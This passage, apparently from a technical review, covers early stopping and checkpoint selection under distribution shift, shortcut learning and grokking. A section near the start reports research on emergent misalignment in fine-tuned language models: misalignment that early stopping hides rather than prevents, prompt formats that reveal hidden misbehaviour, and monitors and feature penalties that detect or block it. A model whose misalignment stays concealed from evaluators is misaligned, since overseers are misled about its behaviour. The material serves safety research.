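The last column shows a percentage of what fine-tuning had taught by the final step, not points of accuracy. If fine-tuning raised the rate of insecure code from 10 to 80 percent (invented numbers), keeping 75 percent of that progress would mean a rate of 62.5 percent, an ID drop of 17.5 points. That is still much smaller than the drop of about 51 points at the early peak in the card game.

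OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't use an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4o. They instead lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of its default, which kept 97.7 percent of the task performance and removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

### Problems with the safe checkpoint

Seven runs from five models is a small sample, and the definition of "safe" is lenient. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B finished training 0.99 points less aligned than its twin but counted as unaffected because the p-value was 0.051. Qwen3-235B finished 1.02 points behind its twin with one seed and counted as misaligned. A checkpoint can therefore pass as safe with a gap about as large as that of one that fails. Searching backwards for the latest checkpoint that passes also favours checkpoints that pass by chance.

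The training runs were short, and in three of the affected runs the latest safe checkpoint came at step 28 or later, so some of the 16 unaffected runs might have become misaligned with another pass through the data. The latest safe checkpoint also varied between seeds, from step 12 to step 24 for Qwen3-235B, so a developer can't reuse the stopping step from an earlier run.

The result depends heavily on the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned. The latest safe checkpoint came after 39 percent of the progress on average, and no run had one after 90 percent. One model had no safe checkpoint. They attribute these results to the similarity between bad medical advice and what the alignment test measures. They measured progress in these runs by training loss, not by a test of the skill, so the 39 percent is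 not directly comparable with the 93 percent for code.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible to broad misbehaviour, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misbehaviour after training on insecure code. That correlation comes mostly from the largest few models. Small models are not always safe either, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time after training on bad financial advice, in an experiment described below. In a LessWrong post on work with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney, Jason reported that the choice of optimiser mattered a great deal and model size barely mattered.

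### Testing for the misbehaviour one fears

Ordinary training measurements would not identify any of these safe checkpoints. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect misaligned checkpoints from training loss alone and missed 47 percent of them. A monitor based on seven directions in the model's activations, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, missed only 1.8 percent. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, however, it flagged four before the behaviour appeared, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It also needed data from earlier runs that had become misaligned.

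A developer who tests behaviour directly has to decide which behaviour to test. Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. Truthfulness declined significantly in 13 of the insecure-code runs, while the alignment score declined significantly in seven. In two of the 13, truthfulness declined before the model had learned much of the task. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, scored eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A stopping rule that tracks a single score could therefore miss the kind of misbehaviour that matters most to the developer.

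The wording of the test prompts can hide the problem as well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25 percent when they told it, in a coding-style prompt, to answer inside a Python string. They didn't study early stopping, but a developer who chose checkpoints using only the usual questions would have passed this model.

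Schreiber and Goldstein similarly gave their early checkpoints hostile instructions. When told to be evil, the early DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, closer to its secure twin (36 percent) than to the fully trained model (74 percent). The early Qwen3-235B checkpoint reached 43 to 48 percent under several such instructions, almost as high as the fully trained model's 52 to 53 percent and about twice its secure twin's rate. Stopping early seems to have prevented the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

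### Blocking the features instead

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) train to completion but restrain the internal features that produce the misbehaviour. They first let a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct become misaligned by training it on bad financial advice. They then looked for features that had changed during training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features. They kept 20 features that could make the original model misbehave when pushed in the direction they had changed, and make the misaligned model misbehave less when pushed in the opposite direction.

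They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra penalty:

loss = fine-tuning loss + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)².

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction. (For features that weaken as the model becomes misaligned, the two terms swap places.)

Without the penalty, 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21 percent at λ = 1,000 and 2.8 percent at λ = 100,000, although 12 percent of the answers were incoherent at the higher setting. The same 20 features also worked in other domains, including health and legal advice. Averaged over six domains at λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 percent and task performance by 4.1 percent, both relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's headline claim of up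 to 95 percent less misalignment with no loss of task performance therefore slightly overstates the result for this setting, although a variant with differently chosen features reduced misalignment by 98 percent without a loss.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four others, but not with early stopping. The method's 4.1 percent can't be compared with the 7 percent average loss from stopping early, because the models, tasks and measures all differ. But the method did work on bad advice, the kind of data for which Schreiber and Goldstein found no stopping point with only a small loss.

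Blocking features doesn't remove the need to stop, though. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually came back even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the blocked one didn't prevent this. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with the original model's did remove the misbehaviour, so fine-tuning had probably produced the same effect through other features at or before that layer. Blocking some of those too kept misalignment lower.

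### Whether the skill always comes first

Betley and colleagues had also looked at the order of learning, testing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every 10 steps. The models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in coding before step 40, and in alignment only after about step 40. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports a similar pattern, but Betley and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion and doubted that early stopping would be a simple fix. Coding performance was still improving when the misalignment began, so stopping there would give up some of that improvement. The two papers disagree mainly about whether that loss is small enough to accept.

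Early stopping looks less promising for models fine-tuned on bad advice than for those fine-tuned on code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and saw misalignment jump soon after training began. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared training loss with behaviour on unrelated questions for several models and datasets, and found that behaviour was worse at lower loss in most cases.

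They then looked for an exception by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, some falling smoothly and some rising and falling in cycles. An exception would be a run with both lower training loss and better alignment than another run. With 24 test questions, the largest such alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points on sets of 200 and 320 questions, which suggests that most of it was noise. For this model and dataset, changing the schedule did not let the model learn the task without also learning the misbehaviour.

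Loss and skill are different measures of progress, so this contradicts the insecure-code result less directly than it seems to. A model that already writes insecure code for nearly every request can still lower its loss by matching the sample answers more closely. If misalignment follows the loss, it can keep growing after the skill has levelled off, and a developer who cares only about the skill can stop training before that further growth. It is unclear how much room this leaves on tasks other than insecure code, since Zhang and colleagues did not track skill separately.

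Fine-tuning on real answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site also caused broad misalignment. The most downvoted answers caused more of it, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. A developer who stopped early when training on the upvoted answers would give up a useful skill.

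## Cases in which training longer improves accuracy under shift

Stopping early can prevent a model from learning the core feature if it learns that feature late in training. In example B of the two-feature model, the core feature overtook the shortcut late, so an early checkpoint was less accurate on both ID and shifted data. The same can happen in real networks, often after ID accuracy has levelled off and further training seems unnecessary.

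### Objects in unfamiliar positions and lighting

In *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021), Sakai, Sunagawa and colleagues call training far beyond that point *late stopping*. They trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on four datasets: digits in nine positions on a grid, toy vehicles from six directions, computer-rendered cars from ten directions, and household goods under five kinds of lighting. Each object appeared in only some of the conditions during training and in the others during the OOD test.

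This design makes the condition a shortcut. Suppose each of five household objects appears in training under four of the five lights, and each light is missing a different object. A model can then use the light to rule out one object, but in the OOD test that object is always the right answer.

Sakai and colleagues compared ordinary runs of 100 epochs, enough for ID accuracy to level off, with late-stopping runs of 1,000 epochs. They did this on each dataset with low, medium and high shares of the object-condition combinations in the training set. The longer runs had higher OOD accuracy in 9 of the 12 settings. The largest gain, 22.2 points, came with a high share of combinations. Gains on the toy vehicles were small.

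Sakai and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for the short and long runs, using OOD accuracy in an extra trial. A developer without labelled OOD data could not do this, and part of the gain from longer training may come from the learning rate. They also tried an extra loss term that makes the network's activations for images of the same object more similar. This was more reliable than longer training, raising OOD accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings with only 100 epochs.

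They suspect that longer training makes individual neurons respond to one kind of object in all conditions. Across all their experiments, a score for this property had a correlation of 0.89 with OOD accuracy. But the evidence is weak for late stopping specifically. OOD accuracy improved in five of the six settings where the score rose, but also in four of the six where it didn't.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

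Language researchers had seen a similar delay a year earlier. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and related models on MultiNLI and on pairs of Quora questions, which the models had to judge as having the same meaning or not. Word overlap is a shortcut in both datasets. The researchers tested the models on HANS and PAWS, two challenge sets where this shortcut fails. In HANS, the second sentence of each pair uses only words from the first but often doesn't follow from it. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". PAWS contains pairs of questions that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning because of word order.

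In-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT reached 62.5 percent on HANS, compared with 53.8 percent in earlier work with shorter fine-tuning, and 36.1 percent on PAWS, compared with 33.5. In-distribution accuracy was also slightly higher than in the earlier work. The results under shift are still poor, since guessing gets about 50 percent on HANS and BERT scored below 50 percent on PAWS.

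The late gains came from a few training examples that contradict the shortcut. Among MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues found 727 in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not entail it. The Quora data had 247 comparable pairs out of 364,000. Training loss on high-overlap counterexamples in MultiNLI took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than the average loss. When Tu and colleagues removed the pairs that most clearly contradicted the shortcut, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

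The models improved mainly on the kinds of counterexample that appeared in their training data. About 85 percent of the 727 pairs belong to one of the three categories in HANS, and BERT scored 75.8 percent on that category but 59.1 and 52.7 percent on the other two. Models seem to need more examples to learn PAWS than HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, the models quickly reached 100 percent accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90 percent on PAWS.

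A developer who watched only ID data would not have seen the gain in accuracy under shift. ID accuracy stayed flat while ID validation loss rose, so a patience rule on the loss could have stopped training before most of the gain. Tu and colleagues concluded that ID validation data is not enough for choosing when to stop.

### Grammar rules that appear late

The delay can be much longer. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For example, "The bird will chase the fish that can swim" becomes "Will the bird chase the fish that can swim?" A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, or by following the grammatical rule, which is to move the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules disagree on "The bird that can swim will dive", where moving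 the first auxiliary gives "Can the bird that swim will dive?" All the training questions fit both rules, and the OOD test used only sentences where they disagree.

Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers fail this test, but those studies stopped training when ID validation accuracy peaked. Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps. Average OOD accuracy rose from under 40 percent at the early stopping point to nearly 90 percent at the end. On a second task, choosing the right verb form for the subject, it rose from under 50 to nearly 80 percent. Murty and colleagues call this *structural grokking*, after *grokking*, a sudden or gradual improvement on new data long after a model has fitted its training data.

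The training loss did not predict whether or when a model would learn the grammatical rule, since it was flat from about step 10,000 and reached a similar level in the models that never learned it. Murty and colleagues tried networks with 2 to 10 layers. Those of intermediate depth learned the rule most often, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. Training longer therefore helped only some architectures.

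All the training questions fit both rules, so it's odd that a model switches from one to the other. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the switch to another part of the training data, in which the model only has to repeat a statement. Some of these statements have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The bird that can swim will dive". To predict the next word in these, a model has to keep track of which verb belongs to which noun. When Qin and colleagues removed the statements with such a clause, the model didn't learn the grammatical rule with any of 50 random seeds, although ID accuracy was 100 percent every time. When all the repeated statements had such a clause, the models strongly favoured the grammatical rule.

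With a mixture of statement types, OOD accuracy never stabilized in some runs, swinging widely from one checkpoint to the next while ID accuracy stayed perfect. The stable runs ended with OOD accuracy of either 0 or 100 percent, and which one could depend on the random seed. Without OOD data, a developer choosing an early or late checkpoint from an unstable run could get a good or a bad one purely by luck.

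### Features of adjustable complexity

Qiu and colleagues studied what delays learning of the core feature, using synthetic data in which they could set the difficulty of each feature. Each input is a string of bits, each +1 or −1. The core feature is a function of some of these bits and always equals the label. The shortcut is an easier function of other bits. It matches the label with probability λ, so it carries no information about the label when λ = 0.5. The remaining bits are noise.

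They used two kinds of function. The *parity* of d bits is their product, and a network can't do better than chance on it without using all d of them. A *staircase* function is +1 if

x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d ≥ 0

and −1 otherwise, so a network can learn it one term at a time. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data. In both families, a larger d makes the function harder to learn.

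In one study, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units trained on a steady supply of new examples. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. The correlation λ made little difference up to about 0.8, after which the delay grew steeply. Even at λ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. With a limited dataset, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

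The delay follows from how the logistic loss weights examples. Each example pulls on the network in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. Once the network has fitted the shortcut, that probability is 1 − λ where the shortcut is right and λ where it is wrong. These examples make up shares λ and 1 − λ of the data, so the total pull toward the core feature is

λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ).

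Without a useful shortcut, the probability is ½ for every example, so the total is also ½. Learning the shortcut therefore multiplies the pull toward the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, 0.19 at 0.95 and 0.04 at 0.99. This calculation assumes that the rest of the network still outputs almost nothing, so it describes the start of the delay.

Separate sets of neurons encoded the two features. Neurons that had learned the shortcut mostly kept encoding it, while the others gradually learned the core feature. Qiu and colleagues found a similar division in image networks. On Waterbirds, they retrained the last layer once to predict the bird and once to predict the background. The bird classifier relied on 135 neurons and the background classifier on 72, with 6 in common. They also prove that, under certain conditions, shortcut neurons receive no gradient toward the core feature,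 so a small network could run out of neurons to learn that feature.

Long training doesn't always remove the shortcut. At λ = 0.6 the network gradually lost it while learning the core feature, but at high λ it remained, even with a penalty on the weights. At λ = 0.9, before the network has learned the core feature, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes 2.20. This value then falls toward 1.10, the same limit as under the exponential loss. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, only its size relative to the core's contribution falls to zero, although they write that the value itself does. Retraining the last layer on balanced data removed most of what was left of the shortcut. It raised the ratio of the average weight on core neurons to that on shortcut neurons from 1.6 to 57 on parity, and from 1.8 to 17 on staircases.

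### Detectors that come too late or too early

Shortcut detectors such as Just Train Twice and SPARE rely on the network learning the shortcut before the core feature.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, describe a network in which that happens. It has two layers and a cubic activation function, and the weight on each feature grows in proportion to its own square, so a small lead quickly becomes a huge one. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut, and α the share of training examples in which the shortcut is right. The network learns the shortcut first if

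β_c³ < β_s³(2α − 1).

At α = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 3.6 percent stronger than the core feature for the network to learn it first. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns that first. When the shortcut is learned first, the weight on the core feature has hardly moved by the end of this early phase of training, and the network gets every counterexample wrong, so it would be an ideal detector of counterexamples. The theorem covers only this early phase, so it doesn't establish whether the core feature catches up later.

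On Qiu and colleagues' parity data, the network learned the shortcut in a similar early burst, and the detectors worked. With staircases, however, it learned parts of both features at once. Its errors then included many examples where the shortcut was right, because it had not yet fully learned either feature, and it already classified some of the counterexamples correctly.

Detectors were evaluated by their *Jaccard score*, the number of examples in both the detected and the true group of counterexamples, divided by the number in either. If a dataset has 6,000 counterexamples and a detector flags 9,000 examples, 5,000 of them correctly, the score is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5. On a hard staircase task and on pictures of cats and dogs paired with trucks and cars, the best score at any epoch was below 0.5. Retraining with the flagged examples repeated gave a worst-group accuracy of 42 percent on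 the staircase task and 53 percent on the pictures, about as good as guessing. These results already used the best stopping epoch for the detector, so a poor choice of epoch does not explain the failure.

### When a well-fitted shortcut helps

In Qiu and colleagues' data, a stronger shortcut always made the core feature harder to learn. Chou and Hoang found the reverse in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026). Their inputs are sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even, which matches the label in a fraction r of the 16,384 training examples.

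The models were small transformers with one or two layers and one or two attention heads per layer, trained for 15,000 epochs. A run counted as generalising if, at any check, the model got all 2,048 examples right in a test set where the shortcut is always wrong. The table gives the number of runs out of 30 that generalised.

| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
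| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

At r = 0.9, all the models learned the shortcut within the first 100 epochs. Nearly all the one-layer models kept using it for the rest of the run. The two-layer models that escaped the shortcut began to do so from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs after learning it, and they kept their accuracy on the examples where the shortcut works. A patience rule would have ended many of these runs on the first plateau.

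Chou and Hoang explain the escape by *shortcut saturation*. Once a model fits the shortcut well, examples that agree with the shortcut have almost no loss, so they contribute almost no gradient. The counterexamples still have a large loss, and their gradient can reorganise the network if it has room for another circuit. In two-layer, two-head models trained at r = 0.9, the gradient from counterexamples at the end of training was 16.8 times as large as the gradient from the other examples.

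That ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chou and Hoang measured the two gradients on test sets of equal size. In the training data at r = 0.9, examples that fit the shortcut outnumber counterexamples nine to one, so a ratio of 9 only means that the two groups contribute equally to the training gradient. The logistic-loss calculation above also predicts a ratio of 9 for a model that has fitted only the shortcut. The one-layer, one-head models, which never escaped, had a ratio of 8.8. Learning the core feature could have caused the higher ratio in the two-layer models, rather than the other way around, and Chou and Hoang themselves say that their measurements show only correlations.

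The failures at r = 0.5 suggest another possible explanation, which they did not test. The parity of the sum combines the parity of the largest number with that of the sum of the other four. When r is 0.9, a model can start from the largest number and then learn to correct for the other four. When r is 0.5, the largest number alone carries no information about the label, so the model has to learn the whole sum at once. In Qiu and colleagues' data, the shortcut and the core feature use different bits, so learning one does not help the model learn the other. This would explain why the two studies got different results.

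Results on related tasks fit both explanations. When the shortcut was the parity of the first number, two-layer, two-head models again succeeded in 0, 20 and 23 of 30 runs as r increased. Chou and Hoang also replaced odd and even with the remainder after division by three, so an uninformative shortcut was right a third of the time. With the first number as the shortcut, no two-layer model generalised at r = 0.33, but 80 to 93 percent did at r = 0.15 and r = 0.5. When the original task used smaller numbers, which make the sum easier to learn, two-layer, two-head models succeeded in all 10 runs even without a useful shortcut.

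The advantage of a second layer is less general. When the shortcut was the remainder of the largest number, one-layer models with one head succeeded in 15 of 30 runs at r = 0.5, while no two-layer configuration succeeded in more than 8 runs at any ratio. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this.

### What the late gains depend on

In most of these cases, the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut, but something in the training data still rewards the model for learning it. That reward can be small, as with the 727 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, or indirect, as with the statements that Qin and colleagues' models only had to repeat.

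Longer training does not always help, however, even when the training data contain counterexamples. The smallest group in Sagawa and colleagues' version of MultiNLI was about twice as large as the set of 727 pairs, but longer ordinary training did not raise worst-group accuracy, perhaps because the network memorised that group's examples.

Regularisation can discourage memorising, and Murty and colleagues note that penalising large weights sped up grokking in earlier work on arithmetic. But a stronger penalty can make the gain temporary. When Chou and Hoang quadrupled the penalty for two-layer, two-head models at r = 0.9, 21 of 30 runs still reached perfect accuracy on the counterexamples, but 15 of those later fell back almost to the shortcut. For those 15 runs, an early checkpoint and the final one would both have been the wrong choice.

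A short run can also make a temporary decline look permanent. Supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions in mathematics often seems to do little for a language model's other skills. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced this result by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch, then extended training to eight epochs on three models. Scores on several benchmarks for coding, science questions and instruction following fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than before fine-tuning. Mathematics scores recovered faster and kept rising.

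The card-game models showed the opposite pattern, with OOD accuracy rising first and then falling. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that differences between the tasks may explain such conflicting results. One difference is that reading a king as 10 is never wrong in the card game's training hands, so further training does nothing to correct it.

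## How practitioners choose a checkpoint

In many of the experiments above, researchers found the best checkpoint by testing every one on the shifted test data. A developer usually can't do that, because the shifted data don't exist yet or nobody has labelled them. The developer has to save checkpoints during training and choose one using whatever data are available.

### Four stopping signals

| Stopping signal | What it needs | What it misses | How it can mislead |
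|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation accuracy | labelled data held out from the training set | any harm from a shortcut | it can rise as the model relies more on the shortcut |
| Accuracy on another shifted domain | labelled data from a further source, such as a fourth hospital | shortcuts that fail only in the target data | the best checkpoint for one shift may be a bad one for another |
| Worst-group validation accuracy | group labels, and enough examples of the rarest group | shortcuts that nobody has labelled | a handful of rare examples can decide the choice |
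| Accuracy on a sample of the target data | labelled examples from where the model will be used | later changes in the target data | the highest of many scores is partly luck |

Each signal depends on an assumption about the future data. According to *OoD-Bench* (2021), ID validation assumes that training and test data are similar, and validation on a second shifted domain assumes that models which do well there will also do well on the target. The first assumption failed on the tumour slides. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also found checkpoints with high ID validation accuracy that did badly after the shift, and attributed this to the shortcut in the validation set.

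The second assumption can fail too. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) compared selection signals on tasks where a model meets new combinations of familiar attributes. OOD validation accuracy was the worst signal, giving test accuracy 10 points below the best possible choice on average. ID validation accuracy was the best, and a mixture of the two that gave OOD accuracy little weight was less than a point behind it. Choosing by OOD accuracy can select an undertrained model that happens to do well on the shifted validation data.

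*What Does LOL Measure?* (2026) shows how choosing a checkpoint on a sample of the target data can go wrong, even though such a sample seems the safest signal. The task is to brighten dark photographs, and the score, in decibels, measures how close the result is to a well-lit reference photograph. In one benchmark, the reference photographs in the test set are darker than those in the training set. Choosing the checkpoint on that test set raised the test score by 0.92 decibels in one run and 2.03 in another, compared with choosing on validation data. Both times, the chosen checkpoint came from iteration 2,000 and scored about 3 decibels lower on validation data than the best checkpoint. The model at that stage still left its pictures too dark, which brought them closer to the dark test references. On an older benchmark without this effect, choosing on the test set added at most 0.16 decibels.

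The best signal for choosing a checkpoint may be different if that signal also decides when training ends. Apicella and colleagues found that, under a patience rule, it was generally better to monitor the same loss the model was trained on.

### What the main benchmarks allow

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method for handling new domains is incomplete until its inventors say how to select a model. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each split into several domains such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. A network trains on all but one domain and is then tested on the one left out. They compare three rules:

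1. **Training-domain validation.** Hold out a fifth of each training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-out data.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out.** Train several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and test each on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains.
3. **Test-domain validation, or the oracle.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain.

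The oracle rule forbids early stopping. Every network trains for the same number of steps, and only its final checkpoint is evaluated, which limits each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain. Even with this limit, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider the rule a valid way to benchmark methods.

With ERM, the average OOD accuracy was 67.0 percent under the first rule, 63.8 under the second and 68.9 under the third. Most of the gap between the first two comes from Colored MNIST, where digit colour is a shortcut whose relation to the label varies between domains. ERM scored 52.0 percent on this dataset under the first rule and 34.2 under the second. Colored MNIST has only three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. The choice of rule matters much less on the other six datasets, where the averages are 69.5, 68.7 and 70.7 percent.

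*WILDS* allows early stopping on shifted data, as long as the data don't come from the test domain. For each combination of settings, it kept the epoch with the best OOD validation performance, then used the same measure to choose among the combinations. On Camelyon17, this means choosing the epoch by accuracy on data from the fourth hospital and testing on data from the fifth. For wildlife photographs, the training, validation and test sets come from different cameras. Tuning on OOD validation data gave OOD performance similar to or slightly better than tuning on ID validation data.

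*WILDS* seems to contradict DomainBed, where validation on the training domains beat validation on a domain left out of training. *WILDS* suggests that the datasets explain the difference. Its own tend to have many domains, while DomainBed's have few, and these can be as different as cartoons and photographs. Accuracy on one new hospital or camera may predict accuracy on the next, but accuracy on cartoons is a poor guide to accuracy on sketches.

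*WILDS* reports its ID results with the settings tuned for OOD performance, so those results are slightly lower than they could be. Anyone who calculates the loss of ID accuracy from such figures will underestimate it.

*WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, uses different rules for different datasets. In some datasets, a shortcut gives very high training-domain accuracy and very low test accuracy early in training, so ID validation would pick an early checkpoint that relies on the shortcut. For these datasets, the test-domain rule considers only the final checkpoint. For its real-world datasets, *WOODS* also offers a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the best ID validation accuracy in each run, then uses target data to choose between runs. Both rules use the target data once per run.

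VQA-CP, which tests whether models can answer questions about pictures when the common answers change, has a training set and a test set but no validation set. According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), many researchers therefore used the test set to tune their methods and decide when to stop training. These choices had a very large effect on accuracy for yes/no and number questions, so some of the published progress on the benchmark came from selecting on the test set.

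### Choices in medical research

Medical researchers use much the same signals. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) selects models using either held-out data from the training environments or a separate validation environment. In its experiments with an artificial shortcut, the shortcut's strength in the validation environment is between its strengths in training and testing. *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment* (2023) uses data from an unseen site to pick the best model during training, and gives results for ordinary ID validation in an appendix. Its simulation also puts the validation site between the training and test sites.

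This arrangement is favourable because the validation data have already shifted part of the way toward the target. A real hospital can't count on having such data. If the validation hospital differs from the training data in its staining and the next hospital differs in its scanner, a checkpoint that handles the first change may not handle the second.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) studies wrong labels rather than distribution shift, but its way of reporting accuracy would be useful here too. For every method, it reports accuracy at the epoch with the best test accuracy, averaged over the last few epochs, and at the epoch a developer would choose using a validation set with wrong labels. The difference between the first and third figures is the accuracy lost by choosing with that validation set instead of the test set. All of these studies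 are research experiments, and none describes how a hospital chose a checkpoint for a system in use.

### Validation without group labels

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much worst-group test accuracy depends on having group labels in the validation set. They tuned seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, and used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings and the epoch. They then repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. In a separate comparison, they kept the group labels but allowed neither early stopping nor a strong penalty on the weights. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets, and the change in percentage points.

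| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | No early stopping, weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5 | −15.6 | −9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1 | −19.7 | −9.9 |
| Sampling classes equally | no | 76.2 | −13.1 | −6.5 |
| Discarding data to balance classes | no | 69.6 | −24.4 | −8.5 |
| Sampling groups equally | yes | 78.4 | −17.2 | −12.0 |
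| Discarding data to balance groups | yes | 78.8 | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5 | −14.9 | −10.3 |

Group DRO with group labels for the whole training set but none for the validation set would score 65.6 percent, while plain ERM with group labels for the validation set scores 73.5 percent. If only one of the two sets can be labeled, the validation set is the better choice. It is also usually much smaller. In Waterbirds, it has 1,199 images, compared with 4,795 in the training set.

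Early stopping seems to matter little once the groups are balanced by discarding examples, since that method loses only 1.5 points in the last column. Discarding examples to balance only the classes loses 8.5 points. For all the methods with large losses, it's hard to say how much of the loss comes from the missing early stopping and how much from the weak penalty.

These results also raise the question of whether comparisons between methods are fair. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing a model by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection for any method that claims to need no group labels.

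In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded many validation measurements throughout training and worked out where each one would have stopped the run. They compared the worst-group accuracy at that point with the best that an oracle could have picked. None of the measurements used group labels. The table shows the shortfall in points for three of their six datasets and the average over all six. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class.

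| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | −5.0 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | −4.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | −18.6 | −30.9 | −1.9 | −15.0 |

Choosing a checkpoint by worst-class accuracy improves on choosing by overall accuracy and needs only the ordinary class labels. It probably works because the worst group often belongs to a rare class. In CelebA, the worst group is blond men, and only 15 percent of the people in the training set are blond. A checkpoint that performs poorly on blond people in general can have good overall accuracy but not good worst-class accuracy. On MetaShift, where class imbalance is not a major problem, the advantage over overall accuracy almost disappears.

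In example A of the two-feature model, worst-class accuracy would not help. The two classes are equally common, and a model that follows the shortcut gets 95 percent of each right. A practitioner using either worst-class or overall accuracy would therefore choose the late checkpoint, whose accuracy drops to 50 percent when the shortcut is randomised.

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) offers a signal that could handle this case. It first trains a deliberately biased classifier, then sorts the validation examples by their true label and by that classifier's prediction. With K classes there are K² combinations, and the score for a checkpoint is

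score = (1/K²) × the sum of the checkpoint's accuracies on the K² combinations.

Suppose the biased classifier in example A follows the shortcut. A checkpoint that follows the core feature gets 85 percent of every combination right, so it scores 85. A checkpoint that follows the shortcut gets everything right where the shortcut matches the label and everything wrong where it doesn't, so it scores 50. Selecting by this signal therefore yields the robust checkpoint.

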